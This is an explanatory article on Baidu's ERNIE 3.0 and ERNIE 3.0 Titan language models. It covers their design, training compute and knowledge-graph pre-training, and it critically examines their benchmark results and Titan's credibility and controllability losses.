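# ERNIE 3.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan: knowledge integration, credible and controllable text, and online distillation

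## The two models, who built them and how they were trained

ERNIE 3.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are large language models for Chinese. They are neural networks that learn to predict words by training on a large amount of text, and people can then use them to classify passages, answer questions or write. The search company Baidu published ERNIE 3.0 in July 2021. It has 10 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Titan, which Baidu built with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, followed in December 2021. It has the same design as ERNIE 3.0 but is larger, with 260 billion parameters.

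Two papers with many authors in common describe the methods. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) claims that its model integrates knowledge because it learns from a knowledge graph (a database of facts) as well as from running text. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same claim for the larger model. It also claims that two extra training signals make Titan's text credible and controllable, and that small models can learn from Titan while Titan is still training.

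### Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory

Baidu's ERNIE line dates from 2019, and the name stands for "Enhanced Representation through Knowledge Integration". The knowledge was modest at first. ERNIE 1.0 built on BERT, Google's 2018 model, which learned by restoring individual hidden tokens (words or pieces of words; in Chinese, often single characters). ERNIE 1.0 hid whole phrases and names instead. A model can restore a missing "Cheng" in "Peng Cheng Laboratory" from the words on either side, but if the whole name is hidden, it has to use information about the place from the rest of the sentence. ERNIE 2.0, also from 2019, added tasks above the word level, such as putting the shuffled segments of a paragraph back in order, and a way to introduce new training tasks over time. ERNIE 3.0 inherits these methods.

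Peng Cheng Laboratory is a government-backed research institute. Wen Gao, who co-wrote the Titan paper, was its director in November 2023, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The laboratory developed its machine Cloud Brain II jointly with Huawei, and Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) gives the target speed as 1,000 petaFLOPS, or 10^18 operations a second. Gao's slides, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (2020), list 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, which are chips for neural networks, and 2,048 ordinary processors. The slides give 256 teraFLOPS for each Ascend chip, which adds up to about 1,000 petaFLOPS for the machine.

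### Learning from text

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The training software hides part of a text, the model predicts the missing part, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct prediction more likely. This requires no hand-made labels because the hidden text is the correct answer.

The choice of which words to hide during training affects which tasks a model suits. In BERT-style training, the gaps can fall anywhere, and the model uses the words on both sides to fill them. This suits tasks that involve judging a finished text, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. In the style of OpenAI's GPT models, the model is given only the preceding words and predicts the next one. Writing requires this kind of prediction, since a model can produce a text of any length by adding its predictions to the end, one at a time.

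After pre-training, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Zero-shot testing skips this step and gives the model no examples. For example, to sort news stories by topic, Sun and colleagues put each candidate topic into a sentence of the form "This news is about ..." and chose the topic the model scored as most probable. A good fine-tuned score shows that a model is a good starting point for learning a task, while a zero-shot score depends much more directly on what the model learned in pre-training.

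Sun and colleagues designed ERNIE 3.0 to do well at both understanding and writing text. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI published in 2020, learned only by predicting the next word. They cite earlier evidence that models trained this way do relatively poorly when fine-tuned for understanding tasks.

### One shared network, two small ones

Both ERNIE models are stacks of Transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between the tokens of a passage, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token's vector separately. Both models use Transformer-XL, a variant that also carries over a memory of the preceding text. They read at most 512 tokens at once and keep a memory of 128 more, which is used only when generating text.

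The bottom 48 layers form the shared network (the papers' "Universal Representation Module"), and every training task runs through it. On top sit two much smaller task-specific networks of 12 layers each. One is for understanding, and its attention runs in both directions. The other is for generating text, and there each position can draw only on earlier ones. The understanding network learns from several exercises:

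- restoring hidden words, phrases and names;
- putting shuffled segments of a paragraph back in order, as a choice among all possible arrangements (with up to three segments there are 1 + 2 + 6 = 9);
- deciding whether two sentences are neighbours, come from different places in one document, or come from different documents;
- an exercise with the knowledge graph.

The generation network has a single exercise, next-word prediction over long documents.

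Other developers who wanted one model for both understanding and generation usually trained a single Transformer and changed only which words it could attend to for each task. Sun and colleagues instead used shared lower layers with separate upper layers for the two kinds of task, an arrangement already familiar in multi-task learning. They believed that all language tasks rely on the same low-level features, such as vocabulary and syntax, but have incompatible requirements at the top, because understanding depends on the coherence of meaning across a passage and generation depends on context for what comes next. The design also meant that a user with little hardware could fine-tune a small upper network and leave the large shared one unchanged.

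The authors tested the idea on a small scale. They put upper networks of 3 layers, 256 wide, on top of a shared network of 12 layers, 768 wide. In one version, understanding and generation had separate upper networks, and in the other they used the same one. Perplexity on the generation task (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell faster with separate networks, and the gap widened as training went on. This result gives the design limited support. The comparison covers only generation, so it doesn't show whether understanding improved too. The version with separate networks also had more parameters in total, and the shared network was a quarter as deep as ERNIE 3.0's.

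### Where the parameters are

Attention in one layer needs four square matrices, so a layer of width *d* has about 4*d*² attention weights. The feed-forward part has two matrices, one that expands the vector from width *d* to a larger inner width *f* and one that shrinks it back, which makes 2*df* weights. For Titan, with *d* = 12,288, *f* = 196,608 and 48 layers, this gives:

- attention: 4 × 12,288² × 48, about 29 billion;
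- feed-forward: 2 × 12,288 × 196,608 × 48, about 232 billion.

The sum is 261 billion, which matches the paper's "over 260 billion". The same arithmetic works for ERNIE 3.0 if the inner width is the usual four times the layer width.

| Shared network | ERNIE 3.0 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Width | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Attention heads | 64 | 192 |
| Inner feed-forward width | 16,384 (customary ratio) | 196,608 |
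| Attention weights | 3.2 billion | 29 billion |
| Feed-forward weights | 6.4 billion | 232 billion |

Titan is no deeper than ERNIE 3.0, but its layers are three times as wide. Its feed-forward part is 16 times the layer width. With the usual ratio of four, Titan would have had about 87 billion parameters, so the larger ratio accounts for two thirds of its size. GPT-3's layers are as wide as Titan's, but it has twice as many.

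Sun and colleagues enlarged the inner feed-forward width instead of continuing to widen the layers because of memory limits. A language model's output embedding is a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and each vector has to be as wide as the model's layers. As the layers widened, this table became difficult to load on one machine with eight 32-gigabyte cards. The inner feed-forward width doesn't affect the table's size.

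Each task-specific network has twelve layers of width 768, which hold about 85 million weights, again assuming the customary ratio. Together, the two networks make up less than 2% of ERNIE 3.0's parameters and less than 0.1% of Titan's. Fine-tuning only one of Titan's task-specific networks would adjust roughly one in three thousand of the model's parameters.

### Corpus, chips and compute

For ERNIE 3.0, Baidu assembled 4 terabytes of Chinese text in 11 categories, which Sun and colleagues believed to be the largest Chinese pre-training corpus at the time. By their counts, it contains about 540 billion tokens, including 315 billion from web pages and 96 billion from novels, with smaller amounts from questions and answers, medical and legal text, poetry, and the knowledge graph. They removed repeated characters, paragraphs and documents, which they call critical for keeping the model from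 repeating itself, and dropped sentences of fewer than ten words.

They then weighted the categories, counting the older ERNIE 2.0 corpus, which includes encyclopedia articles, 20 times, text from Baidu's search services 7 times, and web pages once. One full pass at those weights would be roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. ERNIE 3.0 trained on 375 billion, less than a third of that, using 384 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs).

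To shorten training, the researchers raised the text length, batch size, learning rate and dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network) together over the first 10,000 steps. In a trial on eight GPUs, this cut the time a small model needed to reach a given level of error from 11.5 hours to 4. It cut the time for a model of 1.5 billion parameters by 48%.

Titan was trained on ERNIE 3.0's corpus plus two datasets for its credibility and control signals, but it needed far more hardware. Sun and colleagues put the storage for GPT-3's parameters and training state at 2.1 terabytes. Scaled by parameter count, Titan would need about 3.1 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of nearly a hundred V100 cards before any computation began. It was trained on two clusters, one of Baidu's V100s and one of the laboratory's Ascend 910s.

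GPUs and Ascend chips needed different ways of dividing the model. Training software cuts a network of this size into stages and passes data from one group of chips to the next, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run. Titan's upper layers are sixteen times narrower than the ones below. Such small layers take little time on a GPU, but an Ascend chip takes longer to start each small operation, so a division that balances the work well on GPUs is uneven on Ascend chips. Ao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle*, compared the GPU layout on 392 Ascend chips with an adapted one on 480. The adapted layout was 2.19 times as fast with 22% more chips. Their largest run used 1,920 chips, a little under half the number in Cloud Brain II.

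The total computation used to train Titan is uncertain. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, estimates it at 1.04 × 10^24 operations. The estimate uses a common rule of thumb, *C* = 6*ND*, in which each of *D* training tokens requires about six operations for each of *N* parameters, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The value of *D* is the weak point, because the Titan paper's account of the training settings doesn't give a number of tokens. The table's compilers inferred 668 billion from the 4-terabyte size of the corpus and assumed that Titan went through it once. The ERNIE 3.0 paper's count for the same corpus is lower by more than 100 billion. If Titan had trained on 375 billion tokens, as ERNIE 3.0 did, the same rule would give 5.9 × 10^23. Both figures are well above the 3.14 × 10^23 that the Titan paper cites for GPT-3, and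 about 25 to 45 times what the rule gives for ERNIE 3.0.

However, neither figure describes the model that Sun and colleagues tested. Titan was still in training when they published, so all of its results come from what they call an "insufficiently pre-trained model", which they expected to improve. The finished model may well score higher. These results are a poor guide to how much 260 billion parameters help, because nobody outside the project knows how far training had got.

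### What became of the models

Baidu and the laboratory announced Titan on 8 December 2021, about two weeks before the paper came out. They called it PCL-BAIDU Wenxin, after the Chinese name of the ERNIE line, according to Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021). *Compute-intensive models* lists Titan as available only through a hosted service with no API, and its training code as unreleased. Few outsiders could have run the model anyway, because at two bytes per parameter the weights alone take up 520 gigabytes, enough to fill thirteen of the 40-gigabyte A100 cards then common in data centres. By contrast, Gao presents the laboratory's Pangu, an earlier Chinese model of 200 billion parameters from Cloud Brain II, as open in code, model and corpus.

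In March 2023 Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot, its rival to ChatGPT. According to a note in *Compute-intensive models*, ERNIE Bot used Titan. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* also lists ERNIE as the model in ERNIE Bot but doesn't specify the version, so Titan's role is plausible but unconfirmed. Such a chatbot also needs training in following instructions, which neither of the 2021 papers describes.

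The current generation is ERNIE 5.5. Baidu trained its Flash Base model on 33.5 trillion tokens and released the weights on 6 November 2026; the model has 280 billion parameters, not many more than Titan, but uses only 14 billion of them for any one token, according to ChinaTechNews's *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu released the weights of a further version, Flash Preview, on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). In 2021 Sun and colleagues had kept to a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, because as far as they knew no sparse model had done better.

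## Knowledge integration and the benchmark results offered as evidence

Sun and colleagues call both models "knowledge-enhanced". The term covers several training tasks, but only universal knowledge-text prediction (UKTP) uses a knowledge graph. It pairs facts from Baidu's graph with sentences from an encyclopedia. Phrase and name masking and the two sentence-level tasks need only plain text.

Evidence for one method of knowledge integration is not evidence for the others. *BERTnesia* (2021), a study of what BERT stores and forgets, credits ERNIE 1.0 with improvements in recognising names and inferring facts. ERNIE 1.0 got its "knowledge" from phrase and name masking, so those improvements are not evidence for the knowledge graph used in ERNIE 3.0.

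### Universal knowledge-text prediction

The graph holds more than 50 million facts. Each is a triple made of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. An invented example is (*The Salt Road*, author, Lin Qiao), which links a novel to its writer. Sun and colleagues turned triples into training material as follows:

1. They took an encyclopedia article, here one titled "The Salt Road", and collected every triple that has the title as its head or tail.
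2. They kept the triples whose two entities appear in the same sentence of the article, such as "Lin Qiao wrote *The Salt Road* while teaching in Chengdu."
3. The training software put the triple and the sentence together and hid either the relation or some words of the sentence.
4. The model predicted the missing part.

When "author" is missing from the triple, the model has to find both names in the sentence and infer their relation from "wrote". It can use the relation in the triple as well as the rest of the sentence when "wrote" is missing.

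In both cases the answer is available from the other half of the pair. The same is true if "Lin Qiao" is missing from the sentence, because the model can copy the name from the triple. Only a word like "Chengdu", which the triple doesn't contain, forces the model to rely on what it learned elsewhere. Sun and colleagues expected UKTP to improve both memorisation and reasoning. It gives a model practice in inferring relations from sentences, but it's less clear how much it makes the model memorise, since the model can often fill the gap without remembering anything.

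The pairing method, a form of distant supervision, also makes mistakes because it assumes that a sentence containing both entities states the relation between them. For example, "Lin Qiao lost the only manuscript of *The Salt Road* on a train" would pass the filter even though it doesn't show who wrote the book. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) excluded some other distantly supervised datasets when training GLM-130B, a rival Chinese-English model, because such datasets "can be extremely noisy".

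Both ERNIE models store what they learned from the graph's triples in their parameters, mixed with everything else they learned, and don't look anything up in the graph when answering a question. Baidu therefore can't correct a fact in either model by editing the graph, and a user can't trace an answer back to a triple.

### How much of the training data comes from the graph

Sun and colleagues count 0.7 billion tokens from the knowledge graph in a corpus of about 540 billion, or 0.13%. They repeated the graph ten times, which raised its share to about 0.6%, or 7 billion of roughly 1,217 billion tokens once every source's repetitions are counted. If ERNIE 3.0's 375 billion training tokens were drawn in those proportions, around 2.2 billion came from the graph, and each fact appeared about three times in training.

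The count of 0.7 billion tokens may not include the encyclopedia sentences used in UKTP. It averages 14 tokens for each of the 50 million facts, which is few for a triple and a sentence together.

A small share of the data could still matter, because triples contain little besides facts, but three exposures is not many. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that language models learned less from new facts presented once than from new facts presented in ten differently worded paragraphs. After a single exposure, models near the end of pre-training even assigned the new facts a lower probability than before. ERNIE 3.0 had better conditions for learning, since its facts were part of pre-training and its encyclopedia text, repeated 20 times, must state many of them again. This makes the model more likely to retain the facts,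 but it also makes it harder to credit the graph for them.

### Evidence that the graph improves performance

The argument for training on a knowledge graph depends on three claims: that UKTP teaches a model something it wouldn't learn from text alone, that this improves its performance on other tasks, and that the benefit persists in models with 10 billion and 260 billion parameters.

The only direct evidence is an ablation, a comparison of the same model with and without one component. Sun and colleagues tested a small model on relation extraction, in which the model classifies the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. Adding UKTP raised the score from 75.56 to 77.36 on SanWen, a dataset of Chinese literature, and from 58.19 to 59.75 on FinRE, a dataset of financial news.

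These gains are useful compared with those from going from ERNIE 3.0 to Titan, which added only 0.11 points on SanWen's test set and 0.27 on FinRE's. However, relation extraction is almost the same task as UKTP with the relation hidden. The result shows that practising a task improves performance on it, which is a much narrower finding than that the model has absorbed world knowledge. Sun and colleagues also report only one score for each version, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

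Zero-shot question answering is offered as further confirmation. The questions in CKBQA were written to be answered from a knowledge graph, but the models received only the question and had to generate the answer from knowledge stored in their parameters.

| Model | Parameters | CKBQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CPM-1 | 2.6 billion | 13.40 |
| PanGu-α | 2.6 billion | 14.61 |
| PanGu-α | 13 billion | 14.21 |
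| ERNIE 3.0 | 10 billion | 20.64 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | 24.12 |

Size doesn't explain ERNIE 3.0's lead over PanGu-α, since the larger PanGu-α model has more parameters than ERNIE 3.0 and does slightly worse than the smaller PanGu-α. The training text might explain it. ERNIE 3.0's corpus was 4 terabytes, compared with 1.1 for PanGu-α, and gave heavy weight to encyclopedias and Baidu's own question-and-answer pages. Titan's further gain can't be evidence that the knowledge graph helps, because both ERNIE models were trained on it.

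Sun and colleagues also compared Titan with GPT-3. They removed the questions that need background knowledge of China and translated the rest into English for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 14.76 and Titan scored 22.84. The two tests differed in language as well as in model, corpus and size.

UKTP trains the understanding network, but the models write their CKBQA answers with the generation network, so anything they learned from UKTP could affect those answers only through the network the two share. The generation network may also have learned from the graph directly. Sun and colleagues noticed that Titan, when asked for a very short text, tends to produce sentences in the style of the graph data, such as "The capital of China is Beijing." If the graph's facts were also in the training text as plain sentences, the models could have learned them through ordinary next-word prediction, without UKTP.

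WebQA, the other zero-shot question set, is even weaker evidence. ERNIE 3.0 averaged 30.74 on it and the larger PanGu-α averaged 9.80, but the questions come from Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site whose pages are also in ERNIE 3.0's training corpus. The cleaning steps Sun and colleagues list remove duplicates but not test questions, so the model may have seen some of the answers. On KdConv, a dataset of conversations about films, music and travel, ERNIE 3.0 scored 23.85 and the best earlier model they list scored 15.75. They also credit the graph for this result, but they didn't train a version without it to check.

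The ERNIE 3.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan papers report no ablation of knowledge integration at 10 or 260 billion parameters, which would have required a second large training run. The benefit of knowledge integration could shrink at that scale because larger models learn more facts from ordinary text, or it could grow because they have more capacity to store facts.

### Tests with random facts

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding facts to language models works for the reason its inventors give. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, they took models that receive relevant facts along with each input and replaced those facts with random ones. If the models were using the content of the facts, their scores should have dropped. In a further test, they replaced the facts with random numbers.

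| Model and test | No added facts | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| LUKE, answering questions on a passage | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

Across 12 datasets, matching facts had no clear advantage over random ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treat the added facts as noise, which helps as slightly altered training examples often do. The control can still show a benefit from matching facts. When they replaced the full graph with a much smaller and cleaner set of concepts, matching facts beat random ones by 3.9 points on FewRel, a relation-extraction dataset.

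Fu and colleagues didn't test Baidu's models. The ERNIE in the table is an unrelated model from Tsinghua University with the same name. They also mainly studied knowledge injection during fine-tuning, in models the size of BERT, and they grant that injection during pre-training has had some successes. Their method still applies to UKTP, however. Sun and colleagues compared models with and without UKTP, but they didn't train a third on mismatched triples and sentences, which would have shown whether the facts themselves were responsible for the gain.

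Two other studies add to the doubts about injection in general. *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) introduces a way to estimate which triples a model has taken in. Fu and colleagues summarise one of its results as showing that more injected data doesn't mean better injection. *Plug-and-Play Knowledge Injection for Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) reports that attaching four existing knowledge modules to models without further training lowered scores in most cases. The researchers got consistent improvements only after training a small network to translate the stored facts into a form the model could use. UKTP doesn't have this particular problem, since the model learns from the facts as ordinary tokens.

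### The 54 and 68 datasets

Sun and colleagues claim that ERNIE 3.0 beats the previous best models on 54 Chinese tasks and that Titan does so on 68 datasets. These counts are the main evidence for the models' overall quality, though it is hard to tell from them how much the knowledge graph contributes.

Of the 54 datasets, 45 test understanding and 9 test text generation. Most of the earlier records belonged to much smaller models, such as ERNIE 2.0 and a Chinese version of RoBERTa, so it is unsurprising that a model with 10 billion parameters beat them. CPM-2, with 11 billion, is a fairer comparison. Sun and colleagues report that ERNIE 3.0 beats it by 1.2 points on LCQMC, a test of recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, and by 0.6 on C3, a multiple-choice reading test. The gaps are often wider on generation tasks. ERNIE 3.0 scores 75.00 against CPM-2's 69.37 on school mathematics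 problems, and 48.46 against 35.88 on summarising short texts. ERNIE 3.0 therefore has some advantage beyond its size, but its corpus, its design or the knowledge graph could explain it.

For Titan, Sun and colleagues state that they count a dataset once for each way they test it. Their results tables list 30 datasets tested with fine-tuning, 9 few-shot and 29 zero-shot, for a total of 68. All nine few-shot datasets are also among the 29 zero-shot ones, and seven others appear both fine-tuned and zero-shot. That leaves 52 different datasets, some of which are reduced versions of others.

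### From 10 to 260 billion parameters

The two models share a design and a corpus, so comparing them should give some idea of how much the extra parameters help, even though Titan's training was unfinished. The gains after fine-tuning are very small. No score rises by more than 1.8 points, and a few don't rise at all, but some zero-shot scores rise far more.

| Test | Setting | ERNIE 3.0 | Titan |
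|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC, questions with the same meaning | fine-tuned | 90.38 | 90.55 |
| C3, multiple-choice reading | fine-tuned | 86.69 | 87.59 |
| C3, multiple-choice reading | zero-shot | 52.62 | 54.85 |
| AFQMC, sentences with the same meaning | zero-shot | 68.99 | 68.99 |
| CMRC2018, answering from a passage | zero-shot | 16.61 | 30.41 |
| CMRC2017, filling in a missing word | zero-shot | 56.66 | 74.63 |

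Fine-tuning leaves less room for improvement, because the smaller model already does well once it has seen examples. The zero-shot gains aren't all due to size, because some of the test procedures also changed between the two papers. On CMRC2017, ERNIE 3.0 scored each candidate word in turn, while Titan generated a word restricted to those in the passage. The 18-point gain therefore combines the effects of a larger model and a different method. On CMRC2018, the change probably worked against Titan, which had to answer without the wider search that ERNIE 3.0 used, so that gain is more convincing.

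Titan's lead over ERNIE 3.0 on CHID, a test of putting the right Chinese idiom into each blank of a passage, depended on the procedure. Titan scored 86.21 and ERNIE 3.0 scored 77.78, but Titan's score was obtained with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists. The algorithm stops the model from using one idiom for two blanks in the same passage. Without it, Titan scored 77.32, slightly below the smaller model.

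Scores also depend on the number of answer options. In the IFLYTEK test, a model identifies a mobile app's category from its description. Titan scored 79.84 when it chose between the right category and three random wrong ones, where guessing would score 25. On a version from FewCLUE, a Chinese benchmark for learning from few examples, it had to choose among all 119 categories and scored 40.42, where guessing would score less than 1. The 40.42 is still respectable, but only the four-option score could give the impression that the task was nearly solved.

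Even 40.42 depended on the choice of scoring method. Sun and colleagues tried eight. The simplest picks the category that makes the whole text most probable, and with it Titan scored 19.16. The best picks the category *y* with the highest value of

*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*),

where *x* is the description. The division corrects for the fact that a language model favours common words whatever the description contains.

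Sun and colleagues compared these eight methods on five datasets, and on four of them the headline score is the one from the best method. This favors Titan, because some of the best method's advantage will be luck on that particular data. With its second-best method, Titan would have scored below the 13-billion-parameter version of Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model from Inspur, on all four. According to Zeng and colleagues, Yuan's developers also adjusted their scoring to each dataset, so Titan's lead isn't necessarily unfair, but it depends on using the best method for each dataset.

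### SuperGLUE and the human baseline

ERNIE 3.0's best-known result is on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks in English. In July 2021, a version of the model ranked first with a score of 90.6, above the human baseline of 89.8.

ERNIE 3.0's lead over the human baseline comes from a single task, MultiRC, in which the reader marks every correct answer to a question about a passage. ERNIE 3.0 averages 75.9 on the task's two measures, and the human baseline averages 66.9. Without MultiRC, the human baseline is ahead by 93.1 to 92.7. People did better on four of the eight tasks, including one on working out what a pronoun refers to, where their score was perfect. On MultiRC, they got every answer right for only 51.9% of the questions. A careful reader could probably do better than that, so "surpassing human performance" here means scoring higher than a particular group of annotators.

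The result isn't evidence for the knowledge graph either. Sun and colleagues pre-trained the English version on Wikipedia, books, news and web pages, and don't list a graph among the sources. The next two systems, T5 with Meena from Google and DeBERTa from Microsoft, scored 90.4 and 90.3.

### The comparison with GLM-130B

In 2022 Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI published GLM-130B, an open model half Titan's size. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, about half of them Chinese. They compared it with Titan on 12 zero-shot Chinese datasets, and GLM-130B scored higher on all of them. Its average lead was 24.26% on seven datasets from CLUE, a general Chinese benchmark, and 12.75% on five from FewCLUE.

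Much of GLM-130B's lead over Titan on CLUE comes from two reading tests, DRCD and CMRC2018, where Zeng and colleagues report that it is at least 260% ahead. Titan's published exact-match scores were low, at 21.08 on DRCD and 16.62 on CMRC2018. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GLM-130B is suited to such tests because it was trained mainly by filling in blanks of varying length.

Another likely reason for GLM-130B's lead over Titan on the Chinese tests is that 5% of its training tokens came from tasks written as instructions, drawn from 74 datasets. None of these tasks was in Chinese, but several were English tests of the same kind, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. GLM-130B was then given the Chinese tests with English instructions. Titan had no such training, so the results compare training methods as much as models.

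Both Titan and GLM-130B trained on data from a knowledge graph, so comparing them doesn't show what a knowledge graph adds. GLM-130B's instruction data included sentences generated from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and the model had to extract the triples from those sentences. The comparison does show that 260 billion parameters and UKTP weren't enough to keep Titan ahead of a smaller model for a year.

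### Knowledge graphs in later ERNIE models

Baidu's more recent model descriptions emphasise multimodal training over knowledge integration. The model page for *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B* lists joint training on text and images in a sparse design as its first highlight. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio, with one objective for all four: predicting the next group of tokens. A single objective leaves no obvious place for a separate training task like UKTP. Baidu could still be including facts from its knowledge graph as ordinary text, since neither description rules that out.

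## Credible and controllable text

Titan's two extra training signals are the self-supervised adversarial loss, for credibility, and the controllable language modeling loss, for control.

"Controllable" means that a user can specify a text's genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length. The meaning of "credible" is less clear. Sun and colleagues include coherence, clarity and veracity in it, and conclude that their method gives results "factually consistent with the real world". But as evidence that language models can already write credibly, they cite a study of AI-generated misinformation that measured whether readers believed the articles. In that study, 72% of one group of readers found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*.

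A text can be fluent, convincing or written by a person without being true. For example, one of Titan's published samples is a fluent horoscope that predicts money for Librans in late December. The adversarial loss uses only human authorship, because its labels record whether a text came from the corpus or from a language model.

### Learning to recognise generated text

Sun and colleagues built the training data for the adversarial loss from ERNIE 3.0's corpus:

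1. They took 2 million natural paragraphs and labelled them "original".
2. They gave ERNIE 3.0 the first one to three sentences of a paragraph and had it write the rest, up to 512 tokens. They labelled the result "generated".
3. If ERNIE 3.0 reached the limit in the middle of a sentence, they deleted the unfinished sentence, which would have been an easy giveaway.

Titan reads each paragraph, condenses it into a single vector *h*, and uses *h* to estimate how likely each label is. The loss adds up the errors over all the paragraphs:

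*L* = −Σ log *P*(*y* | *h*),

where *y* is the correct label. If Titan gives an original paragraph a 90% chance of being original, the loss for that paragraph is about 0.1. If it gives a generated paragraph the same 90%, the loss is about 2.3. Training therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The method is self-supervised because the labels need no human judgement. Only the classifier is trained, using text that ERNIE 3.0 has already generated, whereas adversarial training usually also trains a generator to fool the classifier. The trained classifier is meant to rank Titan's own outputs, so that Titan can generate several versions of a text and keep the one the classifier rates most like an original.

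The idea comes from GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained GROVER to write news articles, then trained a version of it to classify articles as human- or machine-written. The classifier was 92% accurate on articles from the largest GROVER model, while the best other detectors reached 73%.

Titan's classifier was trained on text from ERNIE 3.0 but has to classify text from a much larger model. When Zellers and colleagues replaced most of their detector's training examples with articles from a GROVER model about a quarter the size, accuracy fell to around 78%. They also considered generating many texts and selecting a few, as Titan's ranking would, but as a way for machine-written text to escape detection. This didn't work well on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, though it may work better on Titan's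 shorter paragraphs.

### Original text and true text

Looking original is not the same as being factually consistent. Suppose a person mistakenly writes on a web page in the corpus that Shanghai is the capital of China, and ERNIE 3.0 continues another paragraph with correct statements about Beijing. The first paragraph is labeled "original" and the second "generated", so a perfect classifier would give the false paragraph the higher score. The corpus also contains many novels, and their invented events count as original too.

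A classifier could still learn to treat falsehood as a clue that text is machine-generated, because ERNIE 3.0 makes factual mistakes and its continuations probably contain more false statements than the paragraphs they replace. But the classifier has easier clues. For example, a generator that picks only from the most probable words never uses some of the unusual words that people do. Zellers and colleagues found that such traces help to identify machine text, and they acknowledge that their detectors "primarily leverage distributional features rather than evidence".

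Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested how well such a detector can recognise falsehood. They had GROVER answer questions about CNN articles, labelled the answers true or false by hand, and retrained GROVER's detector for each task. In another test, they reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing words such as "not".

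| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human answers and GROVER's answers | 83% |
| GROVER's true answers and its false ones | 71% |
| Real articles and articles with two negations changed | 53% |

The detector's 71% accuracy is well above the 51% it would get by always choosing the more common label. However, false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. It did little better than guessing on the altered articles, which resemble the false paragraph written by a person because nearly all of their text is human-written.

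Schuster and colleagues conclude that language models write true and false statements in much the same style, so finding an error such as a wrong date requires information from outside the text. In a small test with two volunteers, the one who could look things up scored 0.84 at recognising false answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the one who couldn't scored 0.68. Titan's classifier uses only the text and what Titan learned in training, with no outside sources.

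Sun and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that the classifier lets Titan discard text with repeated words, clumsy sentences or contradictions. This is much more plausible, because such faults are probably more common in ERNIE 3.0's writing than in the corpus, and a model can detect them without knowing anything about the world. Removing contradictions would also remove some errors, since two conflicting statements can't both be true.

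The Titan paper doesn't test either claim directly. Its one experiment on the adversarial loss compares two small 12-layer models, one trained with the loss and one without. The model with the loss got better at restoring hidden words in fewer training steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling real text from generated text helps a model learn what natural sentences look like. That may be right, but the result concerns training speed. Testing the ranking would have taken fairly little compute, because it needs no second model. Titan could write ten answers to each question, and the test would check whether the top-ranked answer is right more often than one picked at random.

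### Labels for genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length

The controllable language modeling loss is ordinary next-word prediction with labels placed before the text. Titan learns how texts with certain labels usually continue, so a user can later supply the labels and have Titan write the text. Most of the labels come from Baidu's existing tools:

| Attribute | Source of the label | Possible values |
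|---|---|---|
| Genre | The part of the corpus the text came from | 11 types, such as novels, law and questions and answers |
| Topic | A topic classifier | 26 topics |
| Keywords | A keyword extraction model | Any names or subjects in the text |
| Sentiment | A sentiment classifier | Positive, negative or neutral |
| Length | A count of tokens | Any number |

Topic, keywords, sentiment and length appear as ordinary words between special markers. Genre is a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors that work like an instruction but don't correspond to words. Each genre has up to 64 of these vectors, and training uses a random number of them each time.

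The paper's example is an article about the football club Chelsea. The input begins with the vectors for news, followed by the topic "Sports", the keywords "Lampard, Chelsea, UCL", the sentiment "Positive" and the length "About 85 words". The article comes next and starts "Lampard said on the 4th that Chelsea".

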